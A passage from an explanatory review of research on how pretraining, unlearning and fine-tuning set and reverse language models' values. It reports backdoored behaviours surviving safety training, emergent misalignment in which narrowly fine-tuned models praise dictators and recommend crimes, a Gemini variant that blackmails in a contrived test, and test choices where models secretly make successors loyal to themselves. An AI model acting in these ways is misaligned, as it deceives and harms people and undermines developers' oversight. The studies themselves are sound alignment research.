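In AGM, contracting by a belief also means giving up enough other beliefs that the remaining ones no longer imply it. Unlearning methods don't do this reliably. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests them on an invented set of family relationships and biographies. If a model is supposed to forget that Ann is Ben's mother but still knows that Ben is Ann's son, it has lost only one wording of the fact. None of the methods could remove even a single fact, along with enough of the facts that imply it, without damaging the model's usefulness.

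The return of unlearned facts also resembles the recovery postulate, under which readopting a belief brings back everything lost with it. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, retraining the model on some of the facts brings back the rest. This is only an analogy, because the mechanisms differ. In AGM, the other beliefs return through conditionals that survive the contraction, as in the Cleopatra example. The dates in the experiment don't imply one another, even conditionally. They seem to return together because unlearning suppressed them together and retraining undoes the suppression.

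### Starting from a network that never knew

Since unlearning leaves so much behind, a developer who wants the unwanted material gone may do better with a network that never contained it. One way to get one is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old model's outputs. Bruce Lee and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They first trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen the material. The two then behaved alike, but a little fine-tuning brought the old ability back. When they instead trained a randomly initialised network on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning, it learned the behaviour without the hidden ability, because the outputs were all it had to learn from and the ability didn't show in them.

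Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then distilling the unlearned model into that copy. More noise takes more computing power to repair but leaves less of the unlearned material to recover. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power.

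Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt. A filtered model can eventually learn the subject, but someone has to teach it from scratch.

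Both routes are harder for values. *Beyond Safe Data* showed that a model can infer a harmful answer from harmless facts, and a disposition such as dishonesty is harder to filter out of a corpus than facts about a virus. Distillation leaves behind only what the old model's outputs don't reveal, so a disposition that still influences those outputs may pass to the new model.

### Elasticity

In the unlearning experiments, the retraining data came from the same subject as the lost knowledge. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2025) makes a broader claim about elasticity, a model's general tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour. The paper counts an aligned model as elastic if a simple procedure and a dataset much smaller than the alignment dataset can bring its behaviour back close to that of the pretrained model.

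This definition compares how much training it takes to undo a change with how much it took to make it, so an elastic change isn't necessarily an overlay. If 10,000 examples make a rude model polite and 500 make it rude again, the change is elastic. But if 500 examples would also make a model rude that had never been rude before, the change counts as a replacement, because restoring the old behaviour takes as many examples as teaching it for the first time.

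Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. To test it, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models, saved three checkpoints along the way, and collected each checkpoint's answers to a set of new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, which continues the fine-tuning, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, which goes back towards pretraining. Across three models and three datasets, the training loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons.

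The difference varied widely. For Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, the loss for one pair of checkpoints was 0.227 going back and 0.323 going forward. For Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, one pair had losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions also use different texts. If the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, any model would have a lower loss on them, even if it had no tendency to return to its earlier behavior.

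Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model returns toward its pretrained behavior faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They repeated the experiment with safe and unsafe answers. The models with more positive training scored higher at first but fell faster during the negative training, and the decline slowed as they approached the pretrained model's level. Ji and colleagues attribute the early fall to rebound and the later slowdown to resistance.

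A fast fall is expected, because a model trained on 10,000 positive reviews gives negative ones a very low probability, and training changes a model most where its predictions are most wrong. But the models with more positive training also ended up *below* the others. A model that starts higher has to pass through the lower scores on its way down. If its score alone determined how fast it fell, it would fall no faster than the others from there and could never end up below them. So the earlier training must have a lasting effect that the score doesn't measure.

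### Model size and pretraining volume

Ji and colleagues found that rebound increased with model size and with the amount of pretraining. They compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and the larger models' scores fell more steeply at first and then levelled off more. A 72-billion-weight model also showed elasticity. They also compared checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. Scores again fell more steeply at first in the checkpoints with more pretraining, and checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend. Both trends appeared when they used DPO for the negative training, and the trend with size also appeared when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards.

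These trends would worry developers if they continued, because models and their training corpora keep growing. But larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so a 7-billion-weight model might pick up negative reviews faster than a 0.5-billion-weight one even if nothing pulls it back towards its pretrained behaviour. To be evidence of such a pull, the comparison would need to show that larger models return to their old behaviour faster than they learn an equally unfamiliar new one.

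Other work supports part of the claim about volume. *Overtrained language models are harder to finetune* tested intermediate checkpoints of three open models and found that extended pretraining can make later instruction tuning work less well. The Kempner Institute's *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* reports that models adapt better to later training if their pretraining used stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. So two models trained on the same corpus could still differ in how easily fine-tuning changes them.

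### The compression theorem

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, because the expected length of the code is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k -\log_2 p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})\Big]$$

which is the usual training loss in different units. They picture a dataset as a tree in which every path from the root is a possible response, weighted by how often it occurs. A model of limited size can learn only the top layers of the tree. The compression rate $\gamma$ is the length of the code divided by the length of the text, so a lower rate means a better fit.

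The theorem considers a model that compresses three datasets together: pretraining data $D_p$, alignment data $D_a$ and a small perturbation $D_t$, which stands for later fine-tuning. Let $k = |D_p|/|D_a|$ be the ratio of pretraining to alignment data, and $l = |D_t|/|D_a|$ the relative size of the perturbation. As the perturbation grows, the rates, adjusted so that they are comparable across datasets, satisfy

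$$\frac{d\gamma_a}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_p}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma_a}{dl} > 0, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_p}{dl} < 0$$

In the version on Peking University's project page, the fit to the alignment data gets worse about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data gets better. In a 2024 version of the paper, both fits get worse, and the alignment fit again does so about $k$ times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further.

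A simplified example shows where the factor $k$ comes from. Suppose the pretraining data contain equal amounts of neutral, careful and careless text. The alignment data are all careful, the perturbation is all careless, and the model predicts each kind in proportion to its share of the pooled data. If we take the loss on each kind to be minus the logarithm of its share, then at the start

$$\frac{dJ_a}{dl} = \frac{1}{k+1}, \qquad \frac{dJ_p}{dl} = -\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

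and the first rate is exactly $k$ times the size of the second. With $k = 1{,}000$, a perturbation one tenth the size of the alignment set raises the alignment loss by about 0.0001 and lowers the pretraining loss by about 0.0000001.

The ratio is a thousand to one, as predicted, but both changes are tiny. Adding the alignment data to the pool raised the share of careful text only from 33.33 to 33.40 per cent. Real safety training can take a model from answering most harmful requests to refusing nearly all of them, because the alignment data come last and the model sees little else at that stage. Later fine-tuning no longer includes the pretraining corpus, so the size of that corpus can matter only through its effect on the weights.

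The theorem also doesn't predict the steeper fall with more pretraining that Ji and colleagues observed in TinyLlama. In the example, doubling the pretraining corpus doubles the ratio but halves the damage to the alignment fit, since $1/(k+1)$ gets smaller. The rates in the 2024 proof shrink with $k$ in the same way, so something other than pooled compression must explain the steeper fall.

Even the factor of 1,000 may be too high, because $\Theta$ leaves out a constant. In the 2024 proof, the ratio is about $k/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ describes the shape of a Pareto distribution, which has a few very large values and many small ones. Ji and colleagues assume that the probabilities of different responses follow such a distribution, and that $\alpha$ is large. If $\alpha$ were 10, a corpus 1,000 times the size of the alignment set would give a ratio of only about 10. They name their assumption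 about the distribution as the main limitation of the theory, and add that they haven't tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

The theorem is best read as describing what happens when one model is fit to both a small dataset and a huge one. The experimental results don't depend on the theorem, but they still have to be explained in a way that fits training on one dataset after another.

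### A trace of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer one that starts from the gradient step. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an aligned answer, and split each change in the score into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's own predictions. If we ignore similarities between examples and look at a single token, the two forces are

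$$F_{\text{drive}} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i, \qquad F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+ \sum_i a_i^2 + \pi^- \sum_i b_i^2$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the probability of an aligned answer and $\pi^-$ is the probability of a non-aligned one. Token $i$ comes next with probability $a_i$ in aligned answers, $b_i$ in non-aligned ones and $p_i$ in the new training data.

The rebound force is the same effect that made the answer "350" less likely in the cake example, where a training step pushed down each rival continuation in proportion to its probability. If a model nearly always refuses, training it on other responses therefore pushes its refusals down strongly. The formula does not include the pretraining corpus. Pretraining still affects which behaviour replaces the refusals as they weaken, but no spring-like force is needed to pull the model toward that behaviour.

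The sums of squares imply that safety training should wear off more slowly when refusals open in varied ways. If a model refuses 90 per cent of the time and always opens with the same word, the refusal part of the force is $-0.9$. With ten equally common openings, it is only $-0.09$. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety examples, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in varied styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster from the same starting level, even when the later training was on Alpaca, which has nothing to do with safety. The stock openings of most refusals may be one reason safety training wears off so easily.

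Huang and colleagues also replicated the return to earlier behaviour, and found it in both directions. Models they had made safe quickly became unsafe again, and models they had made misaligned recovered after a few training steps on benign data. The score fell rapidly to its old level however long the first stage of training lasted. This partly agrees with Ji and colleagues, who found that longer alignment made the fall faster.

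Their most useful experiment adds a third stage. They trained models towards a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed it, and then trained on the original data again. They started the third stage from checkpoints whose scores were as close as possible to the pretrained model's, to make the comparison fair. The models with more training in the first stage learned the behaviour faster the second time. This held for safety, misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews. Since the models had similar scores when the third stage began, those scores couldn't be used to detect the remaining effect of the first stage.

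This comes close to testing whether old values can return, because a tendency to write positively or to refuse harmful requests is a disposition and not only an ability. By the relearning test, the reversal masked the effects of the first stage of training rather than erasing them. But these dispositions came from fine-tuning, not from pretraining.

The result also changes how we might read Deeb and Roger's findings on invented birthdays. Two unlearning methods seemed to remove nearly everything, but a trace can be too weak to produce right answers about other people and still strong enough to speed up relearning. Huang and colleagues point out that elasticity alone doesn't explain the trace, because it should pull models with the same score equally towards pretraining. They also acknowledge that their own theory covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data. They couldn't measure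 the two forces directly in a large model, so the experiments show only that the outcomes fit the theory.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the training examples with the largest gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the target, cause the most reversion to old dispositions. The paper presents this as an extension of elasticity, but the finding fits the gradient account just as well. *Alignment Pretraining* cites elasticity as a reason to shape a model's values during pretraining, but its argument depends only on the experimental finding that later training wears off, whatever the cause.

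### Planted behaviours and the choice of training method

Researchers sometimes plant an unwanted behaviour in a model so that they know exactly what later training should remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that such behaviours can persist through safety training. A model may then behave well in every test its developers run and still misbehave in circumstances the training didn't cover.

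Whether a planted behaviour survives depends heavily on the training algorithm. In 2026 experiments on fairly small models, supervised fine-tuning removed most of a planted habit of following misleading cues in the prompt, DPO usually left it almost intact, and reinforcement learning gave erratic results. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answer directly. Reinforcement learning can fail when the model gives the planted answer every time, because all its responses then get the same score and training has nothing better to reinforce. DPO can raise the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one without making the good answer the more likely of the two.

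Supervised fine-tuning had the easiest case in these experiments, because the developers knew what the planted habit was and trained against it on the same kind of question. The ranking of methods also changes with the task. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on safety-trained models that they had deliberately misaligned. They found DPO the most effective at restoring safety, though it made the models somewhat less useful. A model that has recently lost its safety training may still refuse now and then, which gives DPO refusals to strengthen, whereas a model with a fully ingrained habit may never produce the desired behavior. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated rounds of misalignment and repair left residual effects.

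## How post-training sets the values a model expresses

In ordinary post-training, developers choose most of the data to make a model useful, but the training also shifts the model's stances on issues such as immigration and abortion, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of supporting, opposing or staying neutral, and they tracked these probabilities through training. They chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics from those that people in 75 countries had asked chatbots. At regular intervals, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers by stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

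They report two numbers for each stance. Drift magnitude is the change in its probability between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability gets close to its highest or lowest point.

The researchers fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on each of two datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot. Alpaca is the set of machine-written instructions also used in the experiments on forgetting. On WildChat, the probability that the smallest Llama model would answer neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9 per cent of training. On Alpaca, that probability rose by 0.01, while the probability that the model would support immigration rose by 0.15.

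WildChat and Alpaca both contain views on immigration, though nobody built either dataset to teach them. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A model trained on GPT-3.5's answers may have learned to respond cautiously more than to hold a moderate opinion, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

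### What preference pairs change

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with DPO and two other preference optimization methods. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. They found that training on two standard preference datasets changed the model's stances little. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style or length, so they give the model little information about which stance to take.

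"Little" understates some of the results. SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 increase in support for immigration from Alpaca, which the paper presents as supervised fine-tuning setting a model's values.

The researchers generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and marked the supportive one as preferred, to see what happens when the answers differ in values. The table compares the resulting change in support for immigration with the change after training on UltraFeedback, one of the standard datasets.

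| Method | Standard pairs | Pairs with opposing stances |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The two columns may not start from the same fine-tuned model, so small differences between them mean little. The weak-contrast explanation fits only DPO. PPO barely moved even when every pair favored the same stance, presumably because of its penalty. SimPO moved about as far on pairs that differed mainly in style as on pairs that differed in stance.

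Standard preference data can also contain conflicting values that nobody noticed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case in the training of OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests, such as writing false information about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction like "no more than 50 words". Goodfire's researchers searched the 378,000 preference pairs for pairs resembling this change and found many in which the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the 30,000 closest matches cut harmful answers by 63 per cent, and swapping the labels on the closest matches cut them by 78 per cent.

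### Pushing a reversed preference back

None of these results shows whether the earlier stance can still be recovered. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that. They took multiple-choice survey questions whose most common answer differs between American Democrats and Republicans. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on various mixtures of the two parties' answers, then trained it again on other mixtures.

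A second round of SFT largely erased the effect of the first. When the second mixture was roughly even, the model ended up balanced between the parties, whatever the first mixture had been. With DPO, more of the first round's effect remained, and an even second mixture left the model close to its first preference.

They then fine-tuned the finished models on the *other* party's answers and checked whether the answers that had matched the favoured party switched. The table gives the percentage that did, for models with two or three stages of earlier training.

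| First preference | Final preference | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Democratic | 29 | 41 |
| Republican | Democratic | 37 | 83 |
| Neutral | Republican | 36 | 44 |
| Democratic | Republican | 35 | 62 |

A model that went from neutral to Democratic never favoured the Republican answers, so it can serve as a rough control for one that did. After two stages, models that had once held the opposite preference had a small advantage over the controls in one direction and none in the other. After three stages, the advantage was large in both directions. The same amount of training brought back far more of the old answers than it could teach the control, which is consistent with later training overlaying the old preference instead of erasing it. The control is rough because the neutral models had seen each party's answers in about half of their early training, and because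 the groups combine different training methods.

Prompts had much less effect. Telling models with a reversed preference to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer flipped at most 6 per cent of their answers. If the later training had only selected between two stances that were both still available, such a direct instruction should have restored the old one more often.

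Liu and colleagues also shrank the weight change from the last stage. After two stages, this flipped 48 to 59 per cent of answers in models whose preference had been reversed, and at most 1 per cent in models where both stages had favoured the same party. The difference is striking, but it is weaker evidence because shrinking the last update partly restores the earlier weights, which would revive an old preference even if the final model had lost it completely.

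### Gemini without its later stages

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares training stages on much larger models. Researchers put the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash through SFT only, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The two versions of each model scored much the same throughout, which the researchers hadn't expected.

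The result shows that the later stages added little on these tests. It doesn't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed, because both versions had gone through those two stages. One reader of the post asked about this, and another suggested that Google's later safety training might just not be very good. The researchers don't extend the finding to other companies' models.

A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), separates the effects of pretraining and post-training on a few odd traits. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo 3 pipeline, using either the original answers or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Gemini's answers, the model tended to blackmail people in a contrived test and to doubt that the year was 2026. With the original answers, these habits largely disappeared,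 so the pretrained model can't be their main source. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps insisting that the answer is wrong, hardly depended on which answers were used. An Olmo model trained on the same data expressed much less distress, which suggests that pretraining contributes to this trait.

### Agents that stay cautious

The evidence that safety training is fragile comes mostly from chat, where being safe means refusing. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies models that act through software tools, where most requests are legitimate and the danger lies in how the model carries them out. In one of the 144 simulated tasks, a user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient without specifying the dose. Before safety training, one model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record, but after training it asked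 the user for the dose.

Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion weights with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness. Let $S$ be the average safety score, with a subscript for the training the model received. Persistence is then

$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

The score is 1 if the helpfulness training did no damage to safety and 0 if it completely undid the safety training. The average was 0.84. When the safety training came second, little of the helpfulness remained, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at two strengths of training.

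DPO's tendency to preserve earlier preferences can't fully explain why caution persisted, because it would have preserved helpfulness too. A simpler explanation is how Plaut built the preference pairs. The two responses in each pair had to differ by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 3. An agent that stops and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that proceeds without asking scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The safety pairs could therefore train the model to prefer asking. The helpfulness pairs would rarely train the opposite preference, because those two responses differ by only one point in helpfulness. If so, caution persisted largely because the later training included few pairs that favored less cautious responses.

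That would still matter in practice, since a developer can choose later data that leave earlier values alone. It also limits the general claim of fragility. Unlike a refusal, asking before acting has no stock opening, and a model may have to do it at any step of a task. But the study covers one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. All of these behavioural measures are also limited, because a model aware of its training may comply without any change in its preferences.

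### Broad misconduct from narrow training

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

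In the control, the user asked for the same vulnerable code for a security course, and training on it caused very little broad misalignment. So the code alone can't be responsible. The difference is in what the answer implies about whoever wrote it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They also got it by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, although a reward contains far less information than a written example. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the bad examples can't merely have removed trained refusals.

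The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They fitted it to pretraining text, compared the features before and after the bad training, and tested those whose activation had increased most. Strengthening one of them made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They named this feature the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the other influential features responded to sarcasm. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models trained by reinforcement learning.

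Wang and colleagues easily reversed the misalignment by fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, but it did not fully remove the original habit of writing insecure code. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

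Some of this speed may come from the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model a second time. Their experiments used one model and mainly one dataset, so they don't overturn the GPT-4o result, but a figure like "40 examples" means little without controlling for answer length.

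### Why so little data is enough

Six thousand pieces of insecure code contain no information about how to praise a dictator, so the model must already have been able to do it. Similarly, a model that answers harmful requests after training on harmless examples must already have known the answers. The recovery after training on secure code supports a similar conclusion about good conduct. Secure code contains no information about dictators either, so it can't have taught the model from scratch to stop praising them. The earlier disposition must have survived the training on insecure code in some form.

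Ability alone doesn't explain why the model's conduct changed on so many subjects together. Selection does. In the persona selection model, insecure code is much more likely to come from a malicious or reckless character, so fine-tuning on it makes that character more probable, and the rest of the character's conduct comes along. In the Bayesian form of the theory, with $h_b$ for the bad character and $h_g$ for the good one, the odds after a set of examples $D$ are

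$$\frac{P(h_b \mid D)}{P(h_g \mid D)} = \frac{P(h_b)}{P(h_g)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, h_b)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, h_g)}$$

Suppose the bad character starts out a million times less probable than the good one, but is ten times more likely to give each insecure answer. Six examples are enough to make the two equally probable. If the user wanted the code for a security course, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, so the odds would stay about the same. The theory therefore explains the control as well as the main result.

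At least in its strict form, this account fails to explain the recovery. After 6,000 such examples, the odds in favour of the bad character would be $10^{5994}$ to one, and 140 good examples would be far too few to reverse them. Gradient training doesn't accumulate evidence this way, because each further example changes the model less as it assigns higher probability to the training answers. If the bad character's probability levels off at 99 per cent, bringing it down to 1 per cent takes a change of 9.2 in log-odds, however many bad examples the model has seen. So if training selects by small steps that shrink as they succeed, the recovery should be quick.

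A rival explanation is that the broad misconduct is a side effect of the weight changes that produce insecure code, with no character involved. Nadaf tried to decide between the two explanations by looking for the character before any bad training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking. For four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, these differences lay in largely overlapping directions.

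Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

This is the best direct evidence for selection, but it has gaps. The model whose activations Nadaf changed also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have blocked learning altogether, not just generalization. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The directions came from a model that had already gone through post-training, so it's unclear whether pretraining created them. The original control also didn't replicate at this scale. Models trained on insecure code gave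 misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

### Evidence against a single switch

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on bad examples does not act maliciously everywhere, which it should if fine-tuning swapped one character for another. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the bad training examples in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model tended to answer more maliciously the closer a prompt was to those examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told a model in its prompt to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

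The format of the training data mattered too. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by about half on average. The misaligned models also did not all share an internal direction. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model *more* misaligned.

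Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning help to predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. The activations accounted for 22 to 52 per cent of the variation in their tests. The earlier model therefore affects the outcome, as selection requires, but this would also be true if the effects of fine-tuning spread to similar prompts.

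The odd traits of Google DeepMind's Gemini also suggest that SFT didn't make it adopt one ready-made "Gemini" character, because the traits didn't come and go together. Doubts about the date depended on the answers to prompts that mentioned dates, whereas blackmail increased when Gemini's answers replaced the originals in almost any small part of the data.

So the simplest version of selection, in which the model picks one character and plays it everywhere, is probably wrong. In a looser version that remains plausible, fine-tuning makes several learned characters or traits more probable, especially on prompts that resemble the training data. This version fits nearly everything, which is a weakness, because ordinary generalisation from similar examples would produce many of the same results. The reason misconduct spreads so broadly is still contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is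 Alike* (2026), a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misconduct separately and compares each bad dataset with a harmless counterpart.

A sharper test would be to pretrain a model on text with hardly any malicious or sarcastic characters to select from, then fine-tune it on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. If the model still began recommending crimes, selection would be the wrong explanation. If it learned to write insecure code but otherwise behaved as before, the result would support the looser version of the selection explanation, which the test could have refuted.

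## Changing values by teaching documents before behaviour

If fine-tuning works partly by raising the probability of characters the model has already learned, a developer could teach the model a better character first. In 2026 several groups tried this by generating documents about how an AI behaves and why, in the style of ordinary pretraining text. They trained a model on these documents before training its behaviour in conversations. Most used some form of synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method used to teach models that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

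Developers intend the documents to add knowledge. A base model has no beliefs about what a future assistant's rulebook requires, so it can learn the requirements without revising any existing belief. But it does have expectations about AIs in general, shaped by depictions from HAL 9000 onwards, and the documents contradict much of its earlier training text on that subject.

Documents might help because examples of good behaviour don't show the motive behind it. An assistant that declines to forge a signature may care about honesty, or it may avoid anything to do with signatures. If both motives would produce every training example, the examples don't change a Bayesian's odds between them, just as insecure code written for a security course barely changed the odds between a good character and a bad one. The model learns from the examples what to do in similar cases, but its earlier training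 determines which motive it carries over to new cases. Documents can shift the odds between the motives before the model sees the examples. By the same reasoning, documents should matter much less once some of the examples fit only one motive.

### Adding good AIs to the corpus

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues compared four models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining corpus. For the other two, they added documents to the ordinary text, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice. The AIs act badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

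The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, meaning those that go against what the developers want. The last column is for models that had also gone through SFT and DPO, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

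| Text about AI | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

A model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so 45 per cent doesn't show a strong leaning towards misconduct. The fall to 9 per cent is still large, and it persisted through post-training. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the last model's rate rose to 13 per cent after post-training. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch, because their post-training safety data dealt mostly with misuse by people, not with AIs seeking power or deceiving their developers.

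After post-training, the model trained on stories of bad AIs (third row) made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. This is surprising, because it should have stayed the worst if models simply came to behave like the AIs in their corpus. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. When the researchers added the bad documents only in a final billion tokens of training, the base model made misaligned choices 74 per cent of the time, and it remained worse than the ordinary model after post-training. Adding half a billion tokens of good documents at the very end left the post-trained model at 9 per cent, the same as adding ten times as many throughout training.

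The main reason for caution is that the documents closely matched the test. The researchers generated thousands of documents for each question they covered. The held-back questions came from a different source but had the same format and dealt with similar dangers. Fiction gave much weaker results. One set of stories consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Models trained on these stories made many more misaligned choices than models trained on the matched documents. Training on the good documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training on bad examples.

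### The same cheeses, two different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested directly whether training on documents can determine which of two motives a model adopts. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. They wrote two specs with the same tastes, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American ones. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

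The two models then diverged on subjects the conversations never mentioned. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

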